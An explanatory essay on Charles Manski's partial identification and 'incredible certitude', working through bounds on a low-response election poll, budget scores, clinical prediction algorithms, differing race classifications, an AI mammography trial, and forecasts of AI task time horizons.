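# Charles Manski's partial identification and "incredible certitude", applied to AI forecasts

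## What is incredible certitude, and what does Manski report instead of a single number?

Partial identification is a branch of econometrics, the study of how to draw conclusions from economic and social data. It deals with quantities that the available data and assumptions can narrow to a range but not to an exact value. Charles F. Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed the approach since the late 1980s. He argues that researchers should report the range. He calls the common alternative, a precise conclusion that rests on assumptions without credible support, "incredible certitude". Manski and his co-authors have applied these ideas to crime, medicine, climate policy and, since 2025, claims about artificial superintelligence. The ideas also apply to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), which often give a single year for the arrival of a technology or a single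 percentage for the chance of a catastrophe.

The program began with two papers on missing information. In 1989 Manski derived bounds on the average outcome in a population when some outcomes are unobserved. In 1990 he did the same for the effects of treatments, where the missing outcome is the one a person would have had under a treatment they did not receive. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that earlier researchers, beginning with the econometrician Ragnar Frisch in 1934, had found such bounds in scattered problems, but that no one studied them systematically until the 1990s. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, classified the ways policy analysts overstate what they know. His book *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013) covered the same subject at length.

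### Sampling error and missing data

A researcher who surveys a random sample of people will get an answer somewhat off the true one for the whole population. This sampling error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished it from an identification problem, which is whatever a researcher still could not learn from an unlimited number of observations.

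Missing survey answers are the simplest case. A pollster who calls twice as many people also gets twice as many refusals, and knows no more than before about how the people who refuse would have answered. Only a different kind of data or an assumption can help.

The bound that Manski derived in 1989 takes a few lines. Let y be an outcome measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In a two-candidate election, for example, y is 1 for a voter who prefers the first candidate and 0 for a voter who prefers the second. Let z be 1 for people whose outcome the researcher can observe and 0 for everyone else. Write E for an average and P for a share of the population. The overall average is then a weighted average of the two groups:

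E(y) = E(y | z = 1) × P(z = 1) + E(y | z = 0) × P(z = 0)

A large random sample reveals the average among observed people, the share observed and the share missing. It reveals nothing about E(y | z = 0), the average among the missing. But since every outcome lies between 0 and 1, that average must too. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible overall average, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

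E(y | z = 1) × P(z = 1) ≤ E(y) ≤ E(y | z = 1) × P(z = 1) + P(z = 0)

The width of the interval is P(z = 0), the share of outcomes that are missing. Econometricians call the interval the identification region, which is the set of all values consistent with the data.

The derivation needs an outcome with a lower and an upper limit. If the outcome has no upper limit, the average of the missing outcomes could be arbitrarily large, so the data alone put no upper bound on the overall average. The data still bound the share of the population at or below any chosen value, because a share always lies between 0 and 1.

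### An election poll with a 1.4 percent response rate

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied the bound to a presidential poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College. The pollsters made more than 190,000 calls to more than 113,000 voters between June 28 and July 2, 2024, and reached 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.36 percent. (The economists' later paper on superintelligence dates the figures to May.) Among the respondents, 49 percent preferred Donald Trump and 41 percent Joe Biden. With the undecided left out, Trump's support was 0.49 / 0.90, or 54.4 percent.

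Assuming nothing about the people who did not respond, Dominitz and Manski (2025) report the region for Trump's support as [0.007, 0.994] in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. The poll on its own therefore rules out little except near-unanimity. The lower end is 0.544 × 0.0136, and adding the missing share of 0.986 gives the upper end.

Standard practice would report 54.4 percent, plus or minus 2.5 points. That margin covers sampling error only. Dominitz and Manski propose a "total margin of error" that also covers the worst bias that non-response could cause. For an estimate placed near the middle of the region it equals

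½ × √[ P(z = 1)² / N + P(z = 0)² ]

where N is the number of respondents. Only the first term falls as N rises, and here it is already negligible. The result is 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points, and an unlimited number of respondents at the same response rate would leave the 49.3 where it is.

Pollsters reduce this range to a single figure by assuming that data are missing at random (MAR). This means that among people with the same recorded traits, such as age and schooling, those who did not answer have the same preferences on average as those who did. The simplest version of the assumption ignores traits and says that E(y | z = 0) = E(y | z = 1). The unknown term then drops out and Trump's support is exactly 0.544, with all of the added precision coming from an assumption about the 98.6 percent of voters who would not take part.

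MAR is well justified in an ideal randomized experiment, where chance alone decides which treatment a person gets and so which outcome goes unseen. Elsewhere, people's choices often decide what a researcher can observe. Economists have long cited the example of wages, which appear in the data only for people who accepted the wage they were offered. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that MAR becomes more believable as researchers record more background traits. Manski replied, in an argument Dominitz and Manski repeat, that no general result supports this, and that outcomes can be missing at random given a short list of traits but not given a longer one. Roderick Little, Rubin's frequent co-author, concedes that the observed data usually cannot show whether MAR holds.

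Many assumptions are weaker than MAR but stronger than assuming nothing. A bounded-variation assumption sets a limit, δ, on how far the average among the missing may differ from the average among the observed. The overall average then lies within δ × P(z = 0) of the observed one. MAR is the case where δ is zero. If respondents and non-respondents differ by at most 5 points in either direction, Trump's support is 0.544 plus or minus 0.05 × 0.986, or about [0.495, 0.593], and the poll no longer establishes who has a majority. A limit of about 4.5 points would be enough to leave the majority uncertain. Dominitz and Manski do not propose the 5-point limit, which is only an illustration.

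Their own examples use other limits. In one of them, non-respondents split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, on the grounds that about two-thirds of voters are partisans who divide evenly between the parties. In another, supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer, so that non-respondents favor Trump by up to 10 points less than respondents do. The same 1,532 interviews yield all of these results:

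| Assumption about non-respondents | Trump's support |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 to 0.994 |
| Between 30 and 70 percent prefer Trump | 0.303 to 0.698 |
| Up to 10 points less favorable to Trump than respondents | 0.445 to 0.544 |
| Within 5 points of respondents, either way (illustration) | 0.495 to 0.593 |
| Same as respondents (MAR) | 0.544 |

### The Law of Decreasing Credibility and six bad habits

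Moving down such a table gives more precise results, but they rest on stronger assumptions. Under what Manski called the Law of Decreasing Credibility, the more a researcher assumes, the less reason others have to believe the result. The law is a caution to researchers rather than a theorem, because credibility is a matter of judgment. Manski offers no scale for measuring it and remarks that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" by "believable" and "believable" by "credible". Two people can therefore accept the law and still disagree about which row of the table to trust. They can agree on the arithmetic that connects each assumption to its result, and weak assumptions tend to win wider agreement than strong ones.

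Incredible certitude is what happens when analysts take the bottom row without a good reason. Manski lists six practices that lead to it:

- Conventional certitude: a prediction that people generally accept as true, though it may not be.
- Dueling certitudes: contradictory precise predictions, each derived from its own unsupported assumptions.
- Conflating science and advocacy: choosing assumptions because they produce a conclusion fixed in advance.
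- Wishful extrapolation: carrying a finding to another population or period on the untenable assumption that nothing relevant differs.
- Illogical certitude: drawing a conclusion that does not follow, such as taking a failure to reject a hypothesis as proof of it.
- Media overreach: premature or exaggerated reporting, as when a newspaper put a result on its front page while only conference slides were public.

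They often occur together. Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, finds the first three in the American debate over global warming.

His longest example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the agency that estimates for the US Congress what a bill would cost. When Manski wrote in 2011, the CBO gave each bill a "score", a single figure for its effect on the budget over ten years, with no measure of uncertainty. In a twenty-five-page letter on March 18, 2010, it predicted that that year's two health care bills would together reduce federal deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. The CBO expressed no doubt about the number, and newspapers repeated it as fact. For the decade after 2019, however, it gave only a "broad range", between a quarter and a half of one percent of gross domestic product. The CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, explained to a congressman that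 uncertainties over the longer period were too great for yearly projections. Manski saw no reason for the uncertainty to begin only in the eleventh year, since the changes Elmendorf listed, in insurance coverage and in how doctors practice, could start soon after the law passed.

Three days after the score appeared, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, published his own estimate that the legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion. The two figures differed by $700 billion, and neither came with a range. Holtz-Eakin rejected the CBO's assumptions and substituted his own, but did not dispute its arithmetic, so a conventional certitude became dueling certitudes. A reader who found both sets of assumptions plausible could not have said whether the law would cut deficits or raise them, and neither figure conveyed that uncertainty.

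Manski proposed that the CBO publish a low score and a high score, each based on plausible assumptions, and use some convention to pick a number between them if the budget rules require a single score. British institutions already did something similar. The Bank of England had published its inflation forecasts as a "fan chart" of probabilities since 1996, and government departments had to state upper and lower bounds on the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

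Manski recommends that researchers report results in layers, first under weak assumptions and then under stronger ones. In 1998 he and the criminologist Daniel Nagin studied whether confining young offenders in Utah to residential facilities leads to more reoffending than other sentences. They first assumed nothing about how judges choose sentences, and could draw only weak conclusions. They then assumed that judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely, and found that confining all offenders would increase reoffending. When they assumed instead that judges confine the offenders they consider riskier, they found that confining all offenders would reduce it. An analyst who had made only one of these assumptions about judges would have published a confident answer. Reporting the results in layers shows that the answer depends on how judges behave, which researchers can study.

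### Choosing an action when the answer is a range

An official with a range still has to decide what to do, and Manski uses decision theory to address this. The state space, S, is the set of situations the decision maker treats as possible. When data and credible assumptions yield an identification region, that region determines S. Let C be the set of available actions, and let w(c, s) be the welfare that action c produces in situation s.

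Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an action if another does at least as well in every situation and better in some. The choice is harder when one action is better in some situations and a different action is better in others. No action is best in such cases, and Manski describes three criteria for making a reasonable choice.

A decision maker who is willing to attach probabilities, π, to the situations can maximize subjective expected welfare, choosing the action whose probability-weighted average result is highest:

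max over c in C of ∫ w(c, s) dπ(s)

One who does not find any set of probabilities credible can use maximin, which looks at the worst result each action could have and picks the action whose worst result is best:

max over c in C of [ min over s in S of w(c, s) ]

Minimax regret also does without probabilities. Regret is the welfare lost in a given situation by not having taken the action that is best there. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

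min over c in C of { max over s in S of [ max over d in C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] }

An invented example shows how the criteria differ. Action A yields welfare of 8 in one situation and 2 in the other. Action B yields 3 in both. Maximin picks B because its worst outcome is 3, while A's is 2. But choosing B could mean 5 units less welfare than the best choice, while choosing A could mean only 1 unit less, so minimax regret picks A. Expected welfare also favors A if the decision maker gives the first situation a probability above one in six.

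Manski prefers minimax regret because, as he argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), an action with small maximum regret is close to the best available one whatever the truth turns out to be. He does not claim that the criterion is uniquely correct, and he accepts that its user can call a choice reasonable but never optimal. All three criteria also depend on the list of situations, and none covers a possibility that nobody has thought to include. Dominitz and Manski point out that too short a list makes some actions look inferior when they are not, and too long a list keeps bad actions in contention.

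### Arguments for the single number

Economists who defend point estimates often cite incentives. Journals reward strong and novel findings, and the public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. Manski retells a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an adviser gives President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." When Manski first presented his bounds in public in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that a client needs a point and cannot be given a bound.

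This plausibly explains what researchers do, but it justifies the practice only if officials and the public cannot cope with uncertainty. Manski answers that most ordinary people give sensible probabilities when asked for them in surveys, and he sees no reason to think officials are less capable. However, that evidence concerns people's own expectations and shows less about what a legislature does with a range. Holtz-Eakin told him that Congress would be highly displeased to receive interval scores. Manski also grants that the available data cannot refute the psychological claim, and that better information may not lead to better decisions in Congress because its members have conflicting aims. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) concludes that certitude has appeal in limited contexts at most and should not be a general practice.

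A more philosophical defense uses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Milton Friedman gave a version of it in 1953, arguing that when several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the choice among them must be partly arbitrary, but simplicity and fruitfulness can guide it. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why a scientist must choose one hypothesis instead of reporting what each predicts. He adds that "simplicity" has no settled meaning, that he knows of no serious basis for thinking simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and that nobody has shown that choosing the simplest one leads to better decisions.

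The principle has many supporters in AI research. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built it into a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007. They gave every possible environment some weight, and simpler environments more, instead of selecting one hypothesis and dropping the rest, so the complaint against them is about where the weights come from. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has since defended a preference for simplicity in machine learning without assuming that the truth is simple. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can be well defined and relevant when comparing algorithms by their computational complexity, but they object to extending the preference to claims about what the world is like.

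The most practical objection is that honest bounds are too wide to use. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the worst possible error of a survey when nothing is known about the missing answers. By 1977 Cochran had decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. The poll seems to support his view, since its 1,532 interviews establish only that Trump's support lies between 0.7 and 99.4 percent.

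Manski replies that a wide region means researchers cannot draw conclusions as strong as they would like. Its width measures how much the assumptions had contributed to those stronger conclusions. In the poll, assuming MAR reduces a range of almost 99 points to a single figure without any additional interviews. Finding the wide range useless doesn't make that figure more credible, though it is a good reason to look for better data or a more defensible assumption.

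The reply is convincing against the single figure but is a weaker defense of the widest bound, because ignoring what one does know is also a mistake, which Dominitz and Manski call nihilism. They say that assuming nothing is not nihilistic when researchers have little understanding of why data are missing. But pollsters do know something about voters, including how many are loyal to a party, so for them the range of 0.7 to 99.4 percent is a starting point. The useful results come from the middle rows of the table, where somebody has to defend the limit. An unsupported limit would be a milder form of incredible certitude. Elections at least offer a check, because the votes are eventually counted. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters combine election results with follow-up studies of non-respondents to learn how much they usually differ from respondents. They caution that past differences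 are a guide only to the extent that the electoral environment has stayed the same.

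## What do bounds change in machine-learning predictions about patients?

Hospitals increasingly use machine-learning programs, which are fitted to past records, to predict which patients are ill or will become ill. These programs usually give one probability per patient. To produce it, developers must make an assumption about past patients whose outcomes nobody recorded, and a different assumption could change how a doctor treats a new patient.

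### A treatment threshold of 15 percent

Manski's main medical example is the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment. For a woman at risk of breast cancer, surveillance might mean regular mammograms, and aggressive treatment might mean a preventive drug or surgery. Aggressive treatment is better for a patient who has the disease or will develop it. It is worse for one who will not, because of its side effects. It becomes the better choice once the probability of illness passes a threshold:

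threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here harm is the welfare a healthy patient loses from treatment, and benefit is the welfare an ill patient gains from it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces the formula to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in 1975. Some clinical guidelines use a probability threshold of this kind. In 2009 an American oncology society recommended that doctors consider a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year probability of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 percent.

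An invented case shows how missing records can affect such a decision. Suppose that under surveillance, a patient's welfare is 1 if they stay healthy and 0 if they fall ill. Treatment prevents the harm of the disease but has side effects, so every treated patient has a welfare of 0.85. The threshold is then 15 percent. A hospital recorded outcomes for 80 percent of similar past patients, and 10 percent of the patients with recorded outcomes fell ill.

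An algorithm that assumes the other outcomes are missing at random predicts a 10 percent risk, and the doctor chooses surveillance. With no assumption about those outcomes, the risk could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the unrecorded patients fell ill, to 28 percent, if all of them did. Surveillance would give the patient 0.13 less expected welfare than treatment if the true risk were 28 percent, and treatment would give 0.07 less than surveillance if it were 8 percent. Minimax regret therefore favors treatment. Manski showed in 2018 that this rule is equivalent to treating whenever the midpoint of the range, here 18 percent, is above the threshold.

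So the same records lead to opposite decisions. But the doctor chooses treatment only because the region includes the possibility that nearly every unrecorded patient fell ill. A doctor who could rule out an illness rate above 70 percent among those patients would choose surveillance under the same rule.

Now suppose the hospital has good reason to believe that between 10 and 30 percent of the unrecorded patients fell ill. The region shrinks to between 10 and 14 percent, entirely below the threshold. Surveillance is best at every value in it, so the doctor can decide without a point estimate. Any upper limit below 35 percent on the share of unrecorded patients who fell ill would have been enough. The hospital can therefore limit a follow-up study to whether that share is above 35 percent.

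In the minimax-regret calculation above, all similar patients receive the same care. Manski showed in 2009 that if a planner may divide them between the two options, the minimax-regret choice is to split them whenever neither option is best throughout the region. In the case with no assumption, treating a randomly chosen 65 percent of patients would lower the maximum regret from 7 points to about 4.6.

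### Testing an algorithm on more than one data set

Developers usually judge a medical algorithm by its accuracy on records not used in training. In K-fold validation, they divide their data into K parts, train the algorithm on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test. In competitions, a referee scores every entry on one test set hidden from the competitors. Neither method would reveal the problem in the invented hospital, because developers and referees can score a prediction only against a recorded outcome, so the test patients also come from the 80 percent.

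In *Comprehensive OOS [out-of-sample] Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue that researchers should replace both methods. They point out that the training data are only one of many samples that chance could have produced, and that future patients may differ from past ones. They quote Matt Taddy, who writes on machine learning in business, as warning that machine learning is "basically limited to predicting a future that looks mostly like the past."

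Their alternative comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory between 1939 and 1950. The researcher lists the possible situations, each of which pairs a population that might have produced the training data with a population that the algorithm might serve. In each situation, the researcher calculates how well the algorithm would do on average across all the training samples that could have arisen. The researcher then compares algorithms by a criterion such as maximum regret. For a choice between two treatments, the regret in situation s is

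|pₛ − threshold| × Qₛ(error)

where pₛ is the true probability of illness and Qₛ(error) is the share of possible training samples that would lead the doctor to the wrong treatment. A frequent error matters little if the true risk is close to the threshold, since the two treatments are then almost equally good.

Dominitz and Manski illustrate the method with liver cirrhosis. A general physician must decide whether to refer a woman to a liver specialist without knowing whether her disease has reached the stage at which the liver can no longer repair itself. They set the threshold for referral at a 40 percent risk that it has. They assume that her risk lies between 20 and 60 percent and differs by at most 10 points from that of men with the same recorded traits. The physician predicts her risk with a weighted average of outcomes for a few such women and men. Giving the men's outcomes some weight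 makes the sample larger, but the men's risk may differ from the women's.

The table gives the maximum regret, in points of welfare, for several sample sizes. Dominitz and Manski estimated each figure by simulating 20,000 samples in every situation on a grid.

| Women | Men | Equal weights | Women only | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
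| 20 | 20 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Without any outcome data, the maximum regret of either choice would be 20 points, so data from even twenty patients help a great deal. The men's outcomes are informative about women only because of the assumed 10-point limit.

Dominitz and Manski warn that weights chosen by K-fold validation or a shared test set could nearly double the maximum regret, but they did not run either procedure on the example. The warning is consistent with the row for 5 women and 15 men, where the maximum regret is 6.5 points using only the women's outcomes and 3.4 points using the best weights. This comparison shows how bad an unlucky choice of weights would be, but not how often either procedure would lead to it.

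The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, which they acknowledge. Their 2026 paper studies a population described by a single trait with four values. They let the illness probability for each value take 21 levels, which gives 194,481 situations, and tried 6,561 combinations of treatment thresholds. This required about 1.28 billion regret calculations for each prediction model. Adding a second trait with four values would raise the number of situations above 10²¹ on the same grid, and clinical algorithms often use dozens of traits.

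Assumptions can reduce the problem. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls as the trait increases, even badly specified models often had a maximum regret close to zero, provided that the thresholds were well chosen. But nobody has yet shown how to do the full evaluation for an algorithm with many inputs. Testing an algorithm on a hospital's own recent patients also provides information about them that calculations over hypothetical populations cannot. There is therefore a stronger case for using Wald's method alongside the existing tests than for replacing them.

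### Accuracy scores and treatment decisions

Medical researchers often summarize a prediction model with a score that ignores what the doctor will do. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects to two of the most common ones.

Mean square error is the average squared distance between the predicted and the true probability, so overestimates and underestimates of the same size count equally. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30 percent and the threshold for treatment is 15 percent. A prediction of 60 percent is off by 30 points but does no harm, because the doctor treats the patient either way. A prediction of 14 percent is off by only 16 points but leads the doctor to choose surveillance, which lowers the patient's expected welfare by 15 points in the invented case.

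The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones. For each cutoff, it plots the share of ill patients the model flags against the share of healthy patients it flags. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Manski objects that both shares are calculated among patients whose illness status is known, while a doctor has the prediction and needs the probability of illness.

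How common a disease is can change the decision about a patient who tests positive. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. If 1 percent of patients have the disease, a flagged patient has about an 8 percent chance of being ill, which is below a decision threshold of 15 percent. If 20 percent have it, the chance is about 69 percent, which is above the threshold. A doctor who knows only that between 1 and 20 percent of patients have the disease can conclude that a flagged patient's chance of being ill is between about 8 and 69 percent. Manski derived bounds of this kind for COVID-19 antibody tests in 2021.

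He also writes that he knows of no coherent way to use the ROC curve to inform clinical decisions. That is too harsh on the curve itself. An analyst who also knows how common the disease is, and the harm and benefit of treatment, can calculate the average welfare at each point on the curve and choose the best cutoff. The criticism is fair when applied to the area under the curve, which combines all cutoffs, including ones no doctor would use.

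### When a study and a clinic classify race differently

Even complete outcome records can leave a wide range of possible risks for a patient if the study and the clinic classify patients differently. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) examine this problem for race and ethnicity in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*. A doctor knows a patient's label under one classification, but the published risk estimates use another. The researchers do not assume that the patient has one true race that one of the classifications gets wrong.

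Suppose a study reports that a share r of a broad group has a disease, and a subgroup makes up a share q of that group. The subgroup's risk is highest if it contains as many of the cases as possible and lowest if it contains as few as possible, so it must lie between

max[0, (r − (1 − q)) / q] and min[1, r / q]

In US health surveys of 25,500 Asian adults from 1999 to 2018, about 9 percent had diabetes and 23 percent were Chinese. A doctor who knew only these two figures could conclude only that between 0 and 39 percent of the Chinese respondents had diabetes. The surveys also recorded the subgroups, and the rate among Chinese respondents was 6.4 percent. The upper bounds for the other three subgroups were between 25 and 45 percent, but their measured rates were between 8 and 11 percent.

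New labels create the same difficulty. In 2024 the US government replaced its separate questions about race and Hispanic ethnicity with a single question. In October 2025, Venkataramani and colleagues put the new question to 955 people who had answered the old ones at least three months earlier, and 12 percent gave a different answer. Of the 154 people who counted as Hispanic under the new question, 44 had not under the old ones. A researcher can't tell from the old data how many of those 44, who make up 29 percent of the new group, have diabetes, so the bound on the diabetes rate among Hispanic respondents runs from 9 to 39 percent. The measured rate was 13.6 percent.

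Both ranges include the 15 percent threshold of the invented case, so a doctor relying on them could not tell which treatment was better. One could assume that each Asian subgroup's risk lies within the range that researchers have found in other ethnic groups, but Venkataramani and colleagues caution that a doctor might still be unable to tell whether diabetes is twice as common among Asian Indians as among Chinese patients, or half as common. A better solution is to record both classifications for a time before switching. The problem does not arise when the clinic's categories merely combine the study's, because a weighted average of the published risks then gives the combined category's risk.

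### What a randomized trial of an AI tool establishes

Randomized trials avoid much of the missing-data problem by design. One example is a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, which enrolled about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

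The trial assigned each woman to a procedure at random, so missing at random is a credible assumption. The trial therefore identifies the average effect of this AI procedure on the women who took part, apart from sampling error.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reading that as proof of no effect would be illogical certitude. Manski describes a trial of a COVID-19 drug combination in which 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care alone. The differences were not significant, so the researchers reported "no benefit." Manski argues that a doctor could reasonably have seen the result as suggestive evidence for the combination.

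A clinic elsewhere that relies on the Swedish result must also assume that it holds for the clinic's own patients and practices. Its patients may differ in age or breast density, its scanners may produce different images, and it may normally have one radiologist read each scan instead of two. Manski does not discuss this trial, but he warns that participants and treatments in trials often differ from those in ordinary practice. Ignoring such differences would be wishful extrapolation.

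A bounded-variation assumption is easier to defend. The gain in the trial was 6.7 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, a clinic that expects its own gain to be within 5 points of that can conclude that AI would raise detection by 1.7 to 11.7 points. If it cannot rule out a difference of more than 6.7 points, it cannot tell from the trial whether AI would help. Both limits are illustrations, and a clinic could replace them with evidence by running a smaller trial of its own.

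### Would a more capable AI solve the problem?

The hard step in all these examples is finding an assumption that is both informative and believable. In their paper on superintelligence, first circulated in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, Dominitz and Manski ask whether AI will become better than people at finding such assumptions. They conclude that current machine learning is not on a path to do so.

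They suggest that intelligence is broadly the ability to specify a realistic state space, meaning a set of possible situations that omits none without good reason and includes none that credible information rules out. They argue that fast calculation is not intelligence, because an abacus or a computer can calculate better than a person without being more intelligent. They concede that their definition moves the vagueness from the word "intelligence" to the word "realistic". In the invented hospital, intelligence would be the ability to discover and justify a range such as 10 to 30 percent for the unrecorded patients.

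Part of their argument is a matter of logic. Two hospitals could have identical records, each missing outcomes for 20 percent of patients. Among the patients with missing outcomes, 10 percent fell ill in the first hospital and 60 percent in the second. The overall risk is therefore 10 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second, so the best treatment differs. An algorithm that receives only the records must recommend the same treatment in both and will be wrong in one. A more intelligent algorithm would face the same limit without new data or an assumption about the missing outcomes. The limit applies equally to people, so it does not rule out machines being better than people at choosing assumptions.

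Dominitz and Manski reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that researchers usually delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with artificial values, and assume by default that data are missing at random. In their view, recording more traits does not make that assumption more credible. It also means that fewer past patients share any particular combination of traits, so a prediction depends more on patients who differ in some way. Deep learning can handle this when the true relationship is built from a few simple parts, each depending on a few traits, but that is another assumption. They also say that the field has paid more attention to the quantity of data than to its quality.

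This evidence is about how researchers have designed prediction algorithms. We can infer less from it about AI systems that can read a hospital's procedures, work out why records are missing and propose a follow-up study, as a human analyst would when looking for a credible limit. Dominitz and Manski report no experiment comparing AI systems with people on this task. They also acknowledge that AI may someday develop an approach to uncertainty that nobody can now imagine, and that companies may have unpublished methods.

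One of their findings is too broad. They report finding no machine-learning work on missing data that used weak assumptions to reach partial identification, but they count the outcome a patient would have had under another treatment as missing data, and machine-learning researchers have bounded such outcomes for years. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, bounded the effects of actions when existing data could not determine them exactly, and used the bounds to guide an algorithm's search for the best action. Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, allowed for unrecorded traits that influence both who receives a treatment and how they fare, and chose a treatment rule by minimax regret relative to existing practice. The finding may still hold for most work on filling gaps in data sets.

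These papers show that people can build partial identification into algorithms, but not that an AI system can find a credible assumption by itself. Researchers could test this directly using records from a hospital that later traced its missing patients. They would give the incomplete records to AI systems and human analysts, ask both for a range and their reasons for it, and then compare how wide the ranges were and how often they contained the true rate.

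## How much do the data say about when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do to the economy?

A fifth of the outcomes were missing in the hospital example, but all of them are missing in a forecast, because nobody has observed the future. The missing share, P(z = 0), is therefore 1, and Manski's bound on a probability runs from 0 to 1. An arrival date has no upper limit, so the data alone cannot give a latest possible date. Any narrower bound has to come from an assumption that connects the past to the future.

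Astronomers also rely on assumptions when they predict the time of tomorrow's sunrise, but centuries of observation support what they assume about orbits. AI forecasters have much weaker evidence for their assumptions. Manski does not appear to have calculated bounds on when advanced AI will arrive, so the ranges here illustrate his method and are not his results.

### From 27 hours to a working month

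METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

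Suppose someone wants to know when the horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. If the doubling time d stays constant, the wait is

d × log₂(167 / 27) = 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months

which gives a date in early September 2027. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.4 to 7.2 months, the wait is between 6 and 19 months. Both limits are illustrations, but the slower one is close to METR's own earlier estimate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

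The past record cannot rule out a change in the trend. A hypothetical S-shaped curve that passes through 27 hours today can stay within 22 percent of the steady exponential at every earlier date, yet level off at 150 hours and never reach 167. On a second hypothetical curve, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. That curve also resembles the recent record, but it reaches 167 hours in less than nine months and becomes infinite after three years.

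| Assumption about the trend (illustrations) | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Growth may stop at any time | No latest date |
| Growth levels off at 150 hours | Never |
| Doubling time between 2.4 and 7.2 months | 6.3 to 18.9 |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 9.5 |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | 8.7 |

A slowdown is a serious possibility. An early 2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but the predicted period lasts another year.

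The starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Combined with the range of doubling times, this widens the wait to between 3 and 28 months.

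It is also unclear whether each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the line to 167 hours assumes that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI will hold for tasks longer than those in the data.

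### From test tasks to real work

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies find those tasks easier to train on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to other areas.

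The missing-data bound also applies here. Suppose 40 percent of the tasks in some job have answers a computer can check, and an AI succeeds at 80 percent of those. If we assume nothing about the other tasks, its success rate across the whole job is between 32 and 92 percent. A forecaster who applies the 80 percent to the whole job assumes that the untested tasks are missing at random.

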